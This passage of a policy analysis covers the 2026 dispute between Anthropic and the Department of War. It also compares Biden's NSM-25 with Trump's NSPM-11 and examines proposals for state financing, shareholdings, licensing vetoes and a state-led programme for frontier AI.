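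The judges divided the same way on 25 September, with Katsas writing the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority held the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority also found no violation of the Constitution. It concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, not because of what the company said, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

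The conflict with Lin's judgment comes partly from the statutes, since an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But both laws concern sabotage and similar interference, and both courts considered the same dispute, so the wording can't explain all of it. The judges mainly disagreed about how much evidence a court should demand when officials say they no longer trust a supplier. Lin wanted some reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the majority in Washington thought it was the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

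In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat. If a firm's insistence on contract terms can count as evidence of a sabotage risk, other suppliers that bargain hard with the department could also be treated as sabotage risks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a law school database entry, still listed the case as open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The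 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

At the start of December, Lin's judgment protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and with defence contractors outside their military work. But the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Department of War's systems.

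### How rivals, former officials and Congress responded

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. The speed of the deal showed how little bargaining power one laboratory has when its competitors are willing to sell. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI said it had obtained as "safety theater". The Information published the message on 4 March, and government lawyers later used it as evidence of hostility, although Hegseth had made his decision on 3 March, before it was published.

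A group of employees from OpenAI and Google, competitors of Anthropic that count the Department of War as a customer, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. In California, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage those who understand the technology best from openly debating catastrophic misuse.

In Washington, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supported the department. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. The number of briefs is not evidence of who was right on the law, but former military leaders had no obvious interest in weakening the department. When some of these supporters backed a rehearing, they also argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI, according to Law360's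 *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director.

The technology industry worried about its own contracts. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained in April of "substantial business uncertainty" while American companies were competing to lead in AI (Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*). After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that more kinds of conduct could now make a contractor a supply chain risk.

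Congress had a formal role because the older law required Hegseth to explain his actions to its committees. The committees did not ask for more information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This is weak evidence that they approved, since his letters had told them so little.

### Essential to security and a risk to it

Within a week, Hegseth suggested that Anthropic might be essential to national security, Trump wrote that the government did not need it, and the department formally designated it a danger. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, since using the act would have meant that the company was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

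The claims that Anthropic is essential to the military and that it is a risk can both be true. If only one factory makes a vital missile part, the military depends on that factory and is therefore in danger if its owner becomes unreliable. By early 2026 Claude was running on military systems during a war, so a department that doubted Anthropic had more reason to worry than it would have had about a minor supplier. The Defense Production Act also lets the president give a company a priority order if he considers the order necessary or appropriate for national defence, without a finding that the company is essential.

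The remedies are harder to reconcile than the claims. If officials fear that a supplier will strike or impose conditions, it makes sense to compel it to deliver. But the designation rested on a fear of secret sabotage, and compulsion makes that problem worse because officials would then be relying on people with a grievance.

The 180-day phase-out is less contradictory than Anthropic claimed. An installed model does not change, so the department could reasonably keep using the version it had tested while it looked for a replacement. But fear of a tampered future version does not fit with what the government did next. In April, Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War,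 was deploying it.

A simpler explanation fits the evidence better: the department valued Claude highly but objected to the conditions attached to it, and Hegseth used his two strongest threats to try to get those conditions removed. Anthropic's importance gave him a reason to want full control, but neither law clearly authorized him to take it. Trump tried a different approach in June by putting new rules for AI contracts into NSPM-11.

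## The 2026 memorandum that replaced it

On his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for NSM-25, but he kept the memorandum itself for more than sixteen months.

### From the change of president to the repeal

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency to review everything officials had done under Biden's revoked order and identify anything that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The review covered NSM-25 because Biden's order had required the memorandum.

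The administration announced no decision on NSM-25 until June 2026, so one can only guess why it waited. One possible reason is that Trump's officials wanted much of what Biden had ordered, including faster permits and wider military use of AI. Another is that the memorandum placed no duties on companies. The review was also designed mainly for agency actions, and agencies could not cancel a president's directive themselves.

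NSM-25 had lost much of its force before the 2026 memorandum replaced it. Biden had described his order on foreign experts as adding to the talent provisions of the 2023 executive order, which no longer applied. In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would also reconsider its earlier restraints.

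### The two memoranda compared

NSPM-11 is six pages long, about a sixth as long as NSM-25. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, compared with 26 for Biden's memorandum. He left out the secretary of commerce, the heads of both White House economic councils and the director of the National Science Foundation. These officials had been responsible for most of Biden's orders on safety testing, economic studies and computing for universities.

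| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Help against foreign spies | "Appropriate" assistance for companies, universities and civil society, with no agency or deadline (3.2(a)) | Partnerships with "willing" companies, which four officials must develop within 120 days (4(c)) |
| Intelligence collection | A review of priorities to cover threats to American AI (3.2(b)(i)) | Priority for collection on threatening foreign AI (4(e)) |
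| AI supply chain | A list of critical nodes (3.2(b)(ii)) | Nothing |
| Foreign investment | CFIUS to consider access to AI secrets (3.2(d)(i)) | Nothing |
| Foreign experts | A national security priority (3.1(b)) | Nothing |
| Government staff | Revised hiring policies and a talent committee (4.1(c), 6(b)(iii)) | Special hiring and pay powers, and a reserve of outside experts (5(a)–(b)) |
| Economic position | Two studies (3.1(c)) | Nothing |
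| Computing | Faster permits for data centres, shared computing for universities, and government facilities (3.1(e)) | A plan for the security agencies' own computing (4(b)) |
| Testing | Voluntary tests of new models, led by the Commerce Department (3.3) | Standard methods for testing the security agencies' systems (5(f)) |
| Suppliers' control over systems | Nothing | No company may be able to disable or secretly alter a system (2(c)) |
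| Ending contracts | Nothing | Required for a "pattern of conduct" against the policy (3(b)) |

In NSPM-11, Trump kept only part of the premise that the private industry's lead is a national security interest. The "decisive and enduring AI advantage" he promised was for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He still told officials to protect the leading companies' technology, but he did not tell them to help the industry grow. In most of the memorandum, he treated the laboratories as suppliers.

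### Protection for companies that want it

On protection, NSPM-11 is more definite than NSM-25. In section 4(c), the White House told the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026. It named "malicious distillation attacks" as one of the threats. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
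- joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies could not do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The NSA already offers contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious internet addresses and scanning their networks for weaknesses. Under section 4(c), a laboratory could get similar help without selling anything to the Pentagon. But every item on the list is optional for the agencies. Universities, which Biden had included in his promise, are no longer covered.

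Help with vetting would be the most valuable item for a laboratory worried about insiders, and the hardest to provide fairly. An agency can check a job applicant against intelligence records that no employer can see. But if it tells the laboratory only that the applicant is a concern, the applicant may be turned down without learning why or having a chance to respond. Foreign researchers would face this risk most often. Trump did not specify what an agency may tell an employer.

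He also gave the FBI no part in section 4(c). The NSA can help a laboratory find the accounts behind a distillation campaign, but the FBI normally handles an approach to one of the laboratory's engineers. The joint strategy that the Senate Intelligence Committee requested in August would fill that gap by involving the FBI.

In Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump set a broad target for intelligence collection, covering foreign chips, models, applications and even AI policies if they threaten American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". Even under that last criterion, agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Biden barred this in Executive Order 14086 in 2022, and Trump did not revoke that order in NSPM-11. An agency could therefore study a Chinese laboratory's training methods to judge a military threat, but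 could not collect them for OpenAI's benefit.

### What Trump left out

The largest omission is skilled immigration. Biden had said that helping foreign AI experts enter the country was a national security priority, whereas Trump's memorandum covers only people who would work for or advise the government. The omission did end the contradiction between NSM-25 and the $100,000 visa fee.

Trump told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to fill government jobs. He also wanted an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who could help when needed. The Office of Personnel Management had 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone. Trump did not say whether members would need citizenship or security clearances, the two requirements that had kept many AI researchers out of this work.

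The 2026 memorandum's lack of an economic assessment matters less, because Biden had asked for his only once and the councils had finished both studies. But Trump's security officials are no longer required to find out whether the industry's lead is growing or shrinking.

The loss of the instruction to CFIUS also matters less than it seems to, because Biden's 2022 order on foreign investment, which NSM-25 had expanded, already directed the committee to consider a deal's effect on American leadership in AI.

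### A laboratory's position as a supplier

Suppose a laboratory offers a model to an intelligence agency on three conditions: the agency may not use it to build profiles of Americans in bulk, the laboratory may suspend the service if the agency does, and the laboratory may update the model whenever it likes.

The laboratory's power to suspend the service would conflict with section 2(c), in which Trump told the security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or to prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so the laboratory would have to give up its automatic updates.

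The wording leaves unclear whether government approval could ever allow a company to keep the power to disable a system. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, treats prior approval as enough. On either reading, a supplier can fail the test without having done anything wrong, because the test concerns what the supplier is able to do.

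This rules out the way most customers use a frontier model. A bank, for example, usually sends its questions to computers that the laboratory owns or rents, and the laboratory can cut the bank off or replace the model overnight. A security agency would need its own copy of the model on machines that the laboratory cannot reach. If a cloud company ran those machines, it would also have to give up its power to shut the model down.

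The government has a good reason to ask for this, since a commander cannot rely on a system that a supplier might switch off during an operation. But the rule also creates a safety risk, because a laboratory that discovers a dangerous flaw will have to wait for approval before repairing the government's copy.

Section 2(c) would not have resolved the dispute with Anthropic, which already met most of the new requirement and objected only to certain uses of Claude.

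It is harder to say whether the memorandum applies to the laboratory's remaining condition, the ban on profiling Americans. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), published in the trade publication Breaking Defense, described NSPM-11 as ordering an end to contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. But the words "any lawful use" do not appear in the memorandum. To apply it to the ban, an agency would have to argue that a promise in a contract gives the company a "capability" to prevent use. That is a stretch, because a promise does not technically prevent the AI from running, but officials who remember the dispute may well make the argument anyway.

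Agencies could also cite the requirement that systems be "steerable", which Trump defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. An agency could argue that a model trained to refuse certain tasks is not steerable enough. The laboratory might then have to train a special version, which is a much larger demand than deleting a clause.

#### Losing the contract

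Section 3(b) penalizes companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems must end their contracts with these companies. The memorandum does not define a pattern or give the company a right to reply. Section 2 also bans using AI to "embed ideological bias", so a laboratory could in principle lose its contracts over the values it trains into a model.

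The order allows two kinds of termination. An agency can end a contract "for convenience" simply because this is in the government's interest. It then normally pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for lost profits. Termination "for default" requires a breach by the company. The agency may then charge the company the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against the company when it bids again. A laboratory that keeps to its contract but refuses new terms has not breached it, so an agency should normally terminate for convenience.

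This is a milder measure than the supply chain designation, and probably a safer one for the government to use, because officials don't have to claim that they fear sabotage. The order covers national security work but not the civilian agencies that had to stop using Claude in February. The Constitution still sets a limit, since the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the government may not end a contractor's work in retaliation for protected speech. A laboratory that lost a contract in a dispute over terms would therefore have a weaker case than one punished for its chief executive's essays.

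Trump applied the rule to subcontracts too, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by selling through another company. A defence software company that builds Claude into a product for the Army may put its own contract at risk, which gives it a reason to choose a different model before any official asks it to.

Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must personally report each waiver to the White House in writing within 30 days. Freedberg suggested that such a waiver could cover the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos. A laboratory with a uniquely good model can therefore keep some government business, but only while officials think they need the model.

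Few laboratories will be in that position for long. In section 4(a), Trump told the agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several companies. In May, the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A laboratory that objects to a contract term now has to bargain with a customer that can buy from its competitors.

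### How supporters and critics received it

The White House argued in its fact sheet that NSM-25 had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on a single supplier. The complaint about dependence has some basis, because Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model approved for classified networks. But NSM-25 is hard to blame for that dependence, since three of Anthropic's rivals also won Pentagon awards while the memorandum was in force.

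OODA Loop's favourable commentary, *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, said AI had become a "strategic national security asset". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, gave a more detailed defence in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz). He argued that the government is in a weak position because it depends on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He saw the contracts, security partnerships and use of several suppliers as ways to gain leverage over the companies that own the technology.

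Trump banned "unlawful" surveillance, but Nguyen also identified the main question that NSPM-11 leaves open, which is whether the laboratory, the president, the courts or Congress decides where the limit lies. He wanted Congress to write the limits into law. His proposal addresses Anthropic's concern better than NSPM-11 does, because the company was worried about surveillance that existing law allows.

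Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies. He approved of holding commanders responsible for the AI they use, but doubted that people would trust this White House to respect the limits on its power. He also asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. Horowitz is more persuasive about the agencies' own use of AI, which Biden also wanted to speed up. Neither description captures the change for the industry, because Trump dropped most of Biden's measures to strengthen it and added new conditions for selling to the government.

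Civil liberties groups objected to the loss of safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little guidance on protecting them. This is a fair criticism of the text, although Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, which could supply the missing detail. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

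Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that the contract rules came from the Anthropic dispute. He thought they came too late to affect the lawsuits but could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost. That option remained useful after the mixed rulings of August and September, since the Pentagon can still refuse to buy Claude under NSPM-11 if the full appeals court in Washington overturns the designation.

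### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump had dealt with the laboratories in a different role, as developers of models that could help criminals and foreign states break into computers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states the premise more clearly than NSPM-11 does. It makes protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries national policy.

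Under the order, officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of how well the model can carry out cyber operations.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
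4. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

Unlike Biden's "frontier AI model", this category has a fixed test. A model must pass a threshold of cyber ability, which the developer may not know. If the threshold stays the same while models improve, the framework will cover more of them every year.

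An earlier draft, which Trump shelved in May, would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. If the American lead is seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 90-day delay would have used up more than 40% of it, and a 30-day delay uses up about 14%. The actual loss should be smaller, because a lab can do its own final testing while the government has the model.

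The order rules out compulsory licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but stressed the institutions it creates. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, described it as a middle ground and noted that several laboratories already submitted models to the Commerce Department for testing.

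Ropes & Gray's emphasis seems right for the longer term. A voluntary review can become hard to refuse once infrastructure operators expect it or an agency prefers to buy reviewed models. The review is also narrower than the testing Biden ordered in section 3.3 of NSM-25, which covered biological, chemical and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. Those orders ended when Trump rescinded NSM-25. Agencies can continue the tests under their other powers, but neither of Trump's June documents requires them to.

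### The deadlines of September and October

Most of the tasks in NSPM-11 were due 90 or 120 days after Trump signed it. The table lists the tasks that matter most to the laboratories.

| Task | Deadline | What the public could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI in national security systems (3(c)) | 3 September 2026 | No duty to publish |
| Classified annex (3(d)) | 3 September 2026 | Nothing |
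| Plan for computing and a test range (4(b)) | 3 September 2026 | No duty to publish |
| Faster buying from several companies (4(a)) | 3 October 2026 | Changes in procurement rules |
| Security partnerships (4(c)) | 3 October 2026 | Announcements, if the partners agree |
| Reserve of outside experts (5(b)) | 3 October 2026 | A start on setting it up |
| Joint strategy on AI risk and security (5(e)) | 3 October 2026 | Publication after a White House review, with no date |
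| Standard test methods (5(f)) | 3 October 2026 | Publication "where appropriate", after a review |

The agencies could therefore have met nearly every deadline without telling the public. That makes Trump's orders as hard to check as Biden's were, and a lack of public announcements is not evidence that the agencies failed. The most visible task was updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, due on 3 September. Senator Gallego (2026) had warned Hegseth about the risks of revising it quickly. There is no sign of a public version.

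The director of national intelligence shared responsibility for most of the tasks due in October. Jay Clayton, Trump's choice for the post, had his confirmation hearing on 15 July, 40 days into the 120-day period. The change of director may have slowed the work, though agency staff could have begun without him.

### The task force under the intelligence director

On 4 October, the day after the last of these deadlines, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he was trying to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

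The members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, whose office was responsible for the reserve of experts. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a member, and Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that he would lead the task force with Clayton.

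A week earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The task force went a little further, and by mid-October it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*.

Ferguson's role makes sense because his commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or compete unfairly. Clayton's role is less obvious because, although he regulated companies as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, a director of national intelligence has no comparable power over American businesses. But he has access to secret information about foreign threats, and his office helps run the partnerships that Trump offered to willing laboratories.

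These two jobs could conflict. A laboratory that discovers a spy on its staff, or a serious weakness in its security, should tell the government quickly. But if it tells Clayton's office, it will be telling an official who also leads the effort to hold AI companies to the law. Clayton could reduce the problem by promising that his task force will not use such reports against the companies that submit them, but that promise would not bind Ferguson's commission.

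## Proposals for state direction or ownership of frontier AI

In NSM-25, Biden relied on partnership with the laboratories, voluntary testing and competition between companies. Trump asked more of laboratories that sell to the security agencies, but neither administration took a stake in a laboratory or claimed the power to stop one from training a model. Others have proposed both, and some want the government to run frontier development itself.

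### Loan guarantees and tax credits

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure. A lender with a federal guarantee gets its money back from the Treasury if the borrower defaults, so it charges less interest. OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its annualized revenue was on track for about $20 billion.

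Friar withdrew the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed them for American chip factories. In late October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres. The extension would also use public money but, unlike a guarantee, would not make taxpayers liable for a failed company's debts.

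Sacks's argument fits NSM-25 well because the memorandum's premise concerns the whole industry's lead. Officials can let one laboratory go bankrupt if its researchers and computers pass to its rivals. The argument would be weaker if several laboratories failed at once, which could happen if they had all borrowed against the same forecast of demand.

The Department of Energy can already lend to power projects. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Guarantees for data centres on the scale Friar had in mind would almost certainly need Congress's approval, because federal budget law requires Congress to appropriate money in advance to cover the expected losses.

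Those losses are easy to overlook. Suppose a guarantee on a $10 billion loan cuts the interest rate by two percentage points, saving the company $200 million a year. If the chance of default is one in ten and the lender would recover half the money, the public should expect to lose $500 million. The country gets data centres sooner, but the government gets no say over the models unless it attaches conditions to the guarantee, as Biden did to his leases of federal land. Officials who have guaranteed a company's debts also have a reason to be less strict with it on safety or competition.

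### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. According to Webull, an investment platform, it bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the government takes shares in exchange for money that Congress had not meant to be given in return for ownership.

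The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote its shares with the board on most matters, so it could profit from the stake but had little formal control. The CHIPS Act lets the commerce secretary make grants and other agreements but does not expressly mention buying shares. Because Intel had consented to the deal, few people were in a position to sue.

Intel is an awkward precedent for the AI laboratories. Private investors paid for most of the laboratories' work, as Buchanan had stressed, so officials have few unpaid grants to convert into shares. Officials would have to buy the shares, receive them as a gift or persuade Congress to take them.

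On 5 June 2026, the day he signed NSPM-11, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg (2026)). He seems to prefer that companies give it shares voluntarily, which was the focus of the talks, according to TechSpot. Altman had promoted the idea to the administration for a year, and people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5% (Axios' *Trump* (2026)).

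Teknisk Ukeblad's *FT*, a Norwegian summary of reporting in the Financial Times, says that Altman offered 5% of OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion. Other American AI companies would give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. The deal might need an act of Congress. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The deal might also benefit OpenAI, since politicians may hesitate to punish a company that every voter partly owns.

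A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public ten times as much, or half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The companies would transfer the shares through a one-time tax payable in stock (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the sovereign wealth fund. Sanders wants the public to use its voting power to block developments that would harm people, such as widespread job losses.

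The fund could not sell its shares, but it could spend 5% of their average market value each year. Sanders expects this to provide an initial dividend of about $1,000 a person. Paying that to 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, which implies a fund worth $6.8 trillion and, since the fund would own half of each company, AI companies worth twice as much. The cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies make no profit. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, would have to pay its shareholders a total of about $43 billion a year for the public's half to yield 5%. Control over the companies' decisions is therefore a more realistic gain than the dividend.

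Congress has broad power to tax, but the Constitution requires it to divide any direct tax on property among the states by population. The companies would make a serious case that a demand for half their stock is such a tax, or else a taking of property without compensation.

A public shareholding would also give the government conflicting interests. If the public had owned half of Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth's designation would have damaged the government's investment, which might have restrained him. But the investment could also make officials reluctant to delay a profitable model that failed a safety test, and a president who chose the board could use its votes to remove the restrictions Anthropic had gone to court over.

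Adam Thierer calls equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He fears that officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, also warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

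Thierer's objection is persuasive against a board with half the votes, but much less persuasive against a small nonvoting stake in every large company. If only OpenAI gave up shares, however, the government would own part of one competitor while regulating and buying from the others. OpenAI would then be close to the kind of national champion that Biden's economic officials had rejected.

### Power to stop a training run

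Amodei proposed a different kind of control in June 2026, arguing that Trump's new order on testing should make the tests compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It would also require developers to secure their weights and training systems and to have a way to report distillation attacks to a designated agency.

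On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, sets them out. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and would work as follows:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- The government, or outside testers with a licence, would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
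- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Once models reached certain levels of ability, officials could stop further training or deployment until safety and security had caught up.

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human guidance. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

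Under this plan, the state would gain a veto but could not tell a laboratory what to build. No existing statute provides such a veto, and Trump ruled out compulsory licensing in his June order. Congress created a similar system for nuclear reactors, which private companies have run under federal licences since 1954. Reactors are easier to supervise, though, because inspectors can track the fuel, while the chips used in a training run may serve ordinary cloud customers the following week.

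The White House prefers voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

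Amodei has critics on both sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The November plan largely answers the first point, because a law would bind Anthropic too. The second is still a fair reason for suspicion, since the leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together.

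But Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is absurdly short and that the race should stop altogether. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous stage, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The waits in Amodei's proposed law would total 12 to 18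 months, which is long enough to matter but also longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because human researchers and older models could keep working during each wait.

Testing also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a weaker framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that this rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If release required approval, a staff shortage would delay developers instead of letting them release models before testing was finished.

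The plan's exemption for smaller companies would protect some competition. Open-weight developers would probably fare worse. Nobody can recall weights after their release, so a cautious tester would block an open model more readily than a closed one.

For the laboratories, the greatest danger is misuse of the veto. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for its speech in early 2026, and under a badly written law the same officials could fail its next model. Anthropic's framework warns against overly broad regulatory power. A law could reduce the danger by requiring written technical reasons and allowing a quick court appeal, though the D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth suggests that an appeal might not help much when officials cite national security.

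### A state-led programme

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. The bipartisan commission, which advises Congress, recommended long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act.

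The companies would have stayed private, but the government would have chosen the goal and paid for the work, as it does with a new bomber. Suppliers of chips or electrical equipment would have had to fill the project's orders first, so a laboratory outside the project might have waited months for parts. The president already has the power to set such priorities, but only Congress could provide the money, and it has not done so. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 was also compared to the Manhattan Project, but it is more modest. It links the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for use in research.

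The commission offered little evidence that China was in the same race. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories and hospitals, the United States would be spending heavily to win a race that China had not entered. A large American programme might also lead China to enter it.

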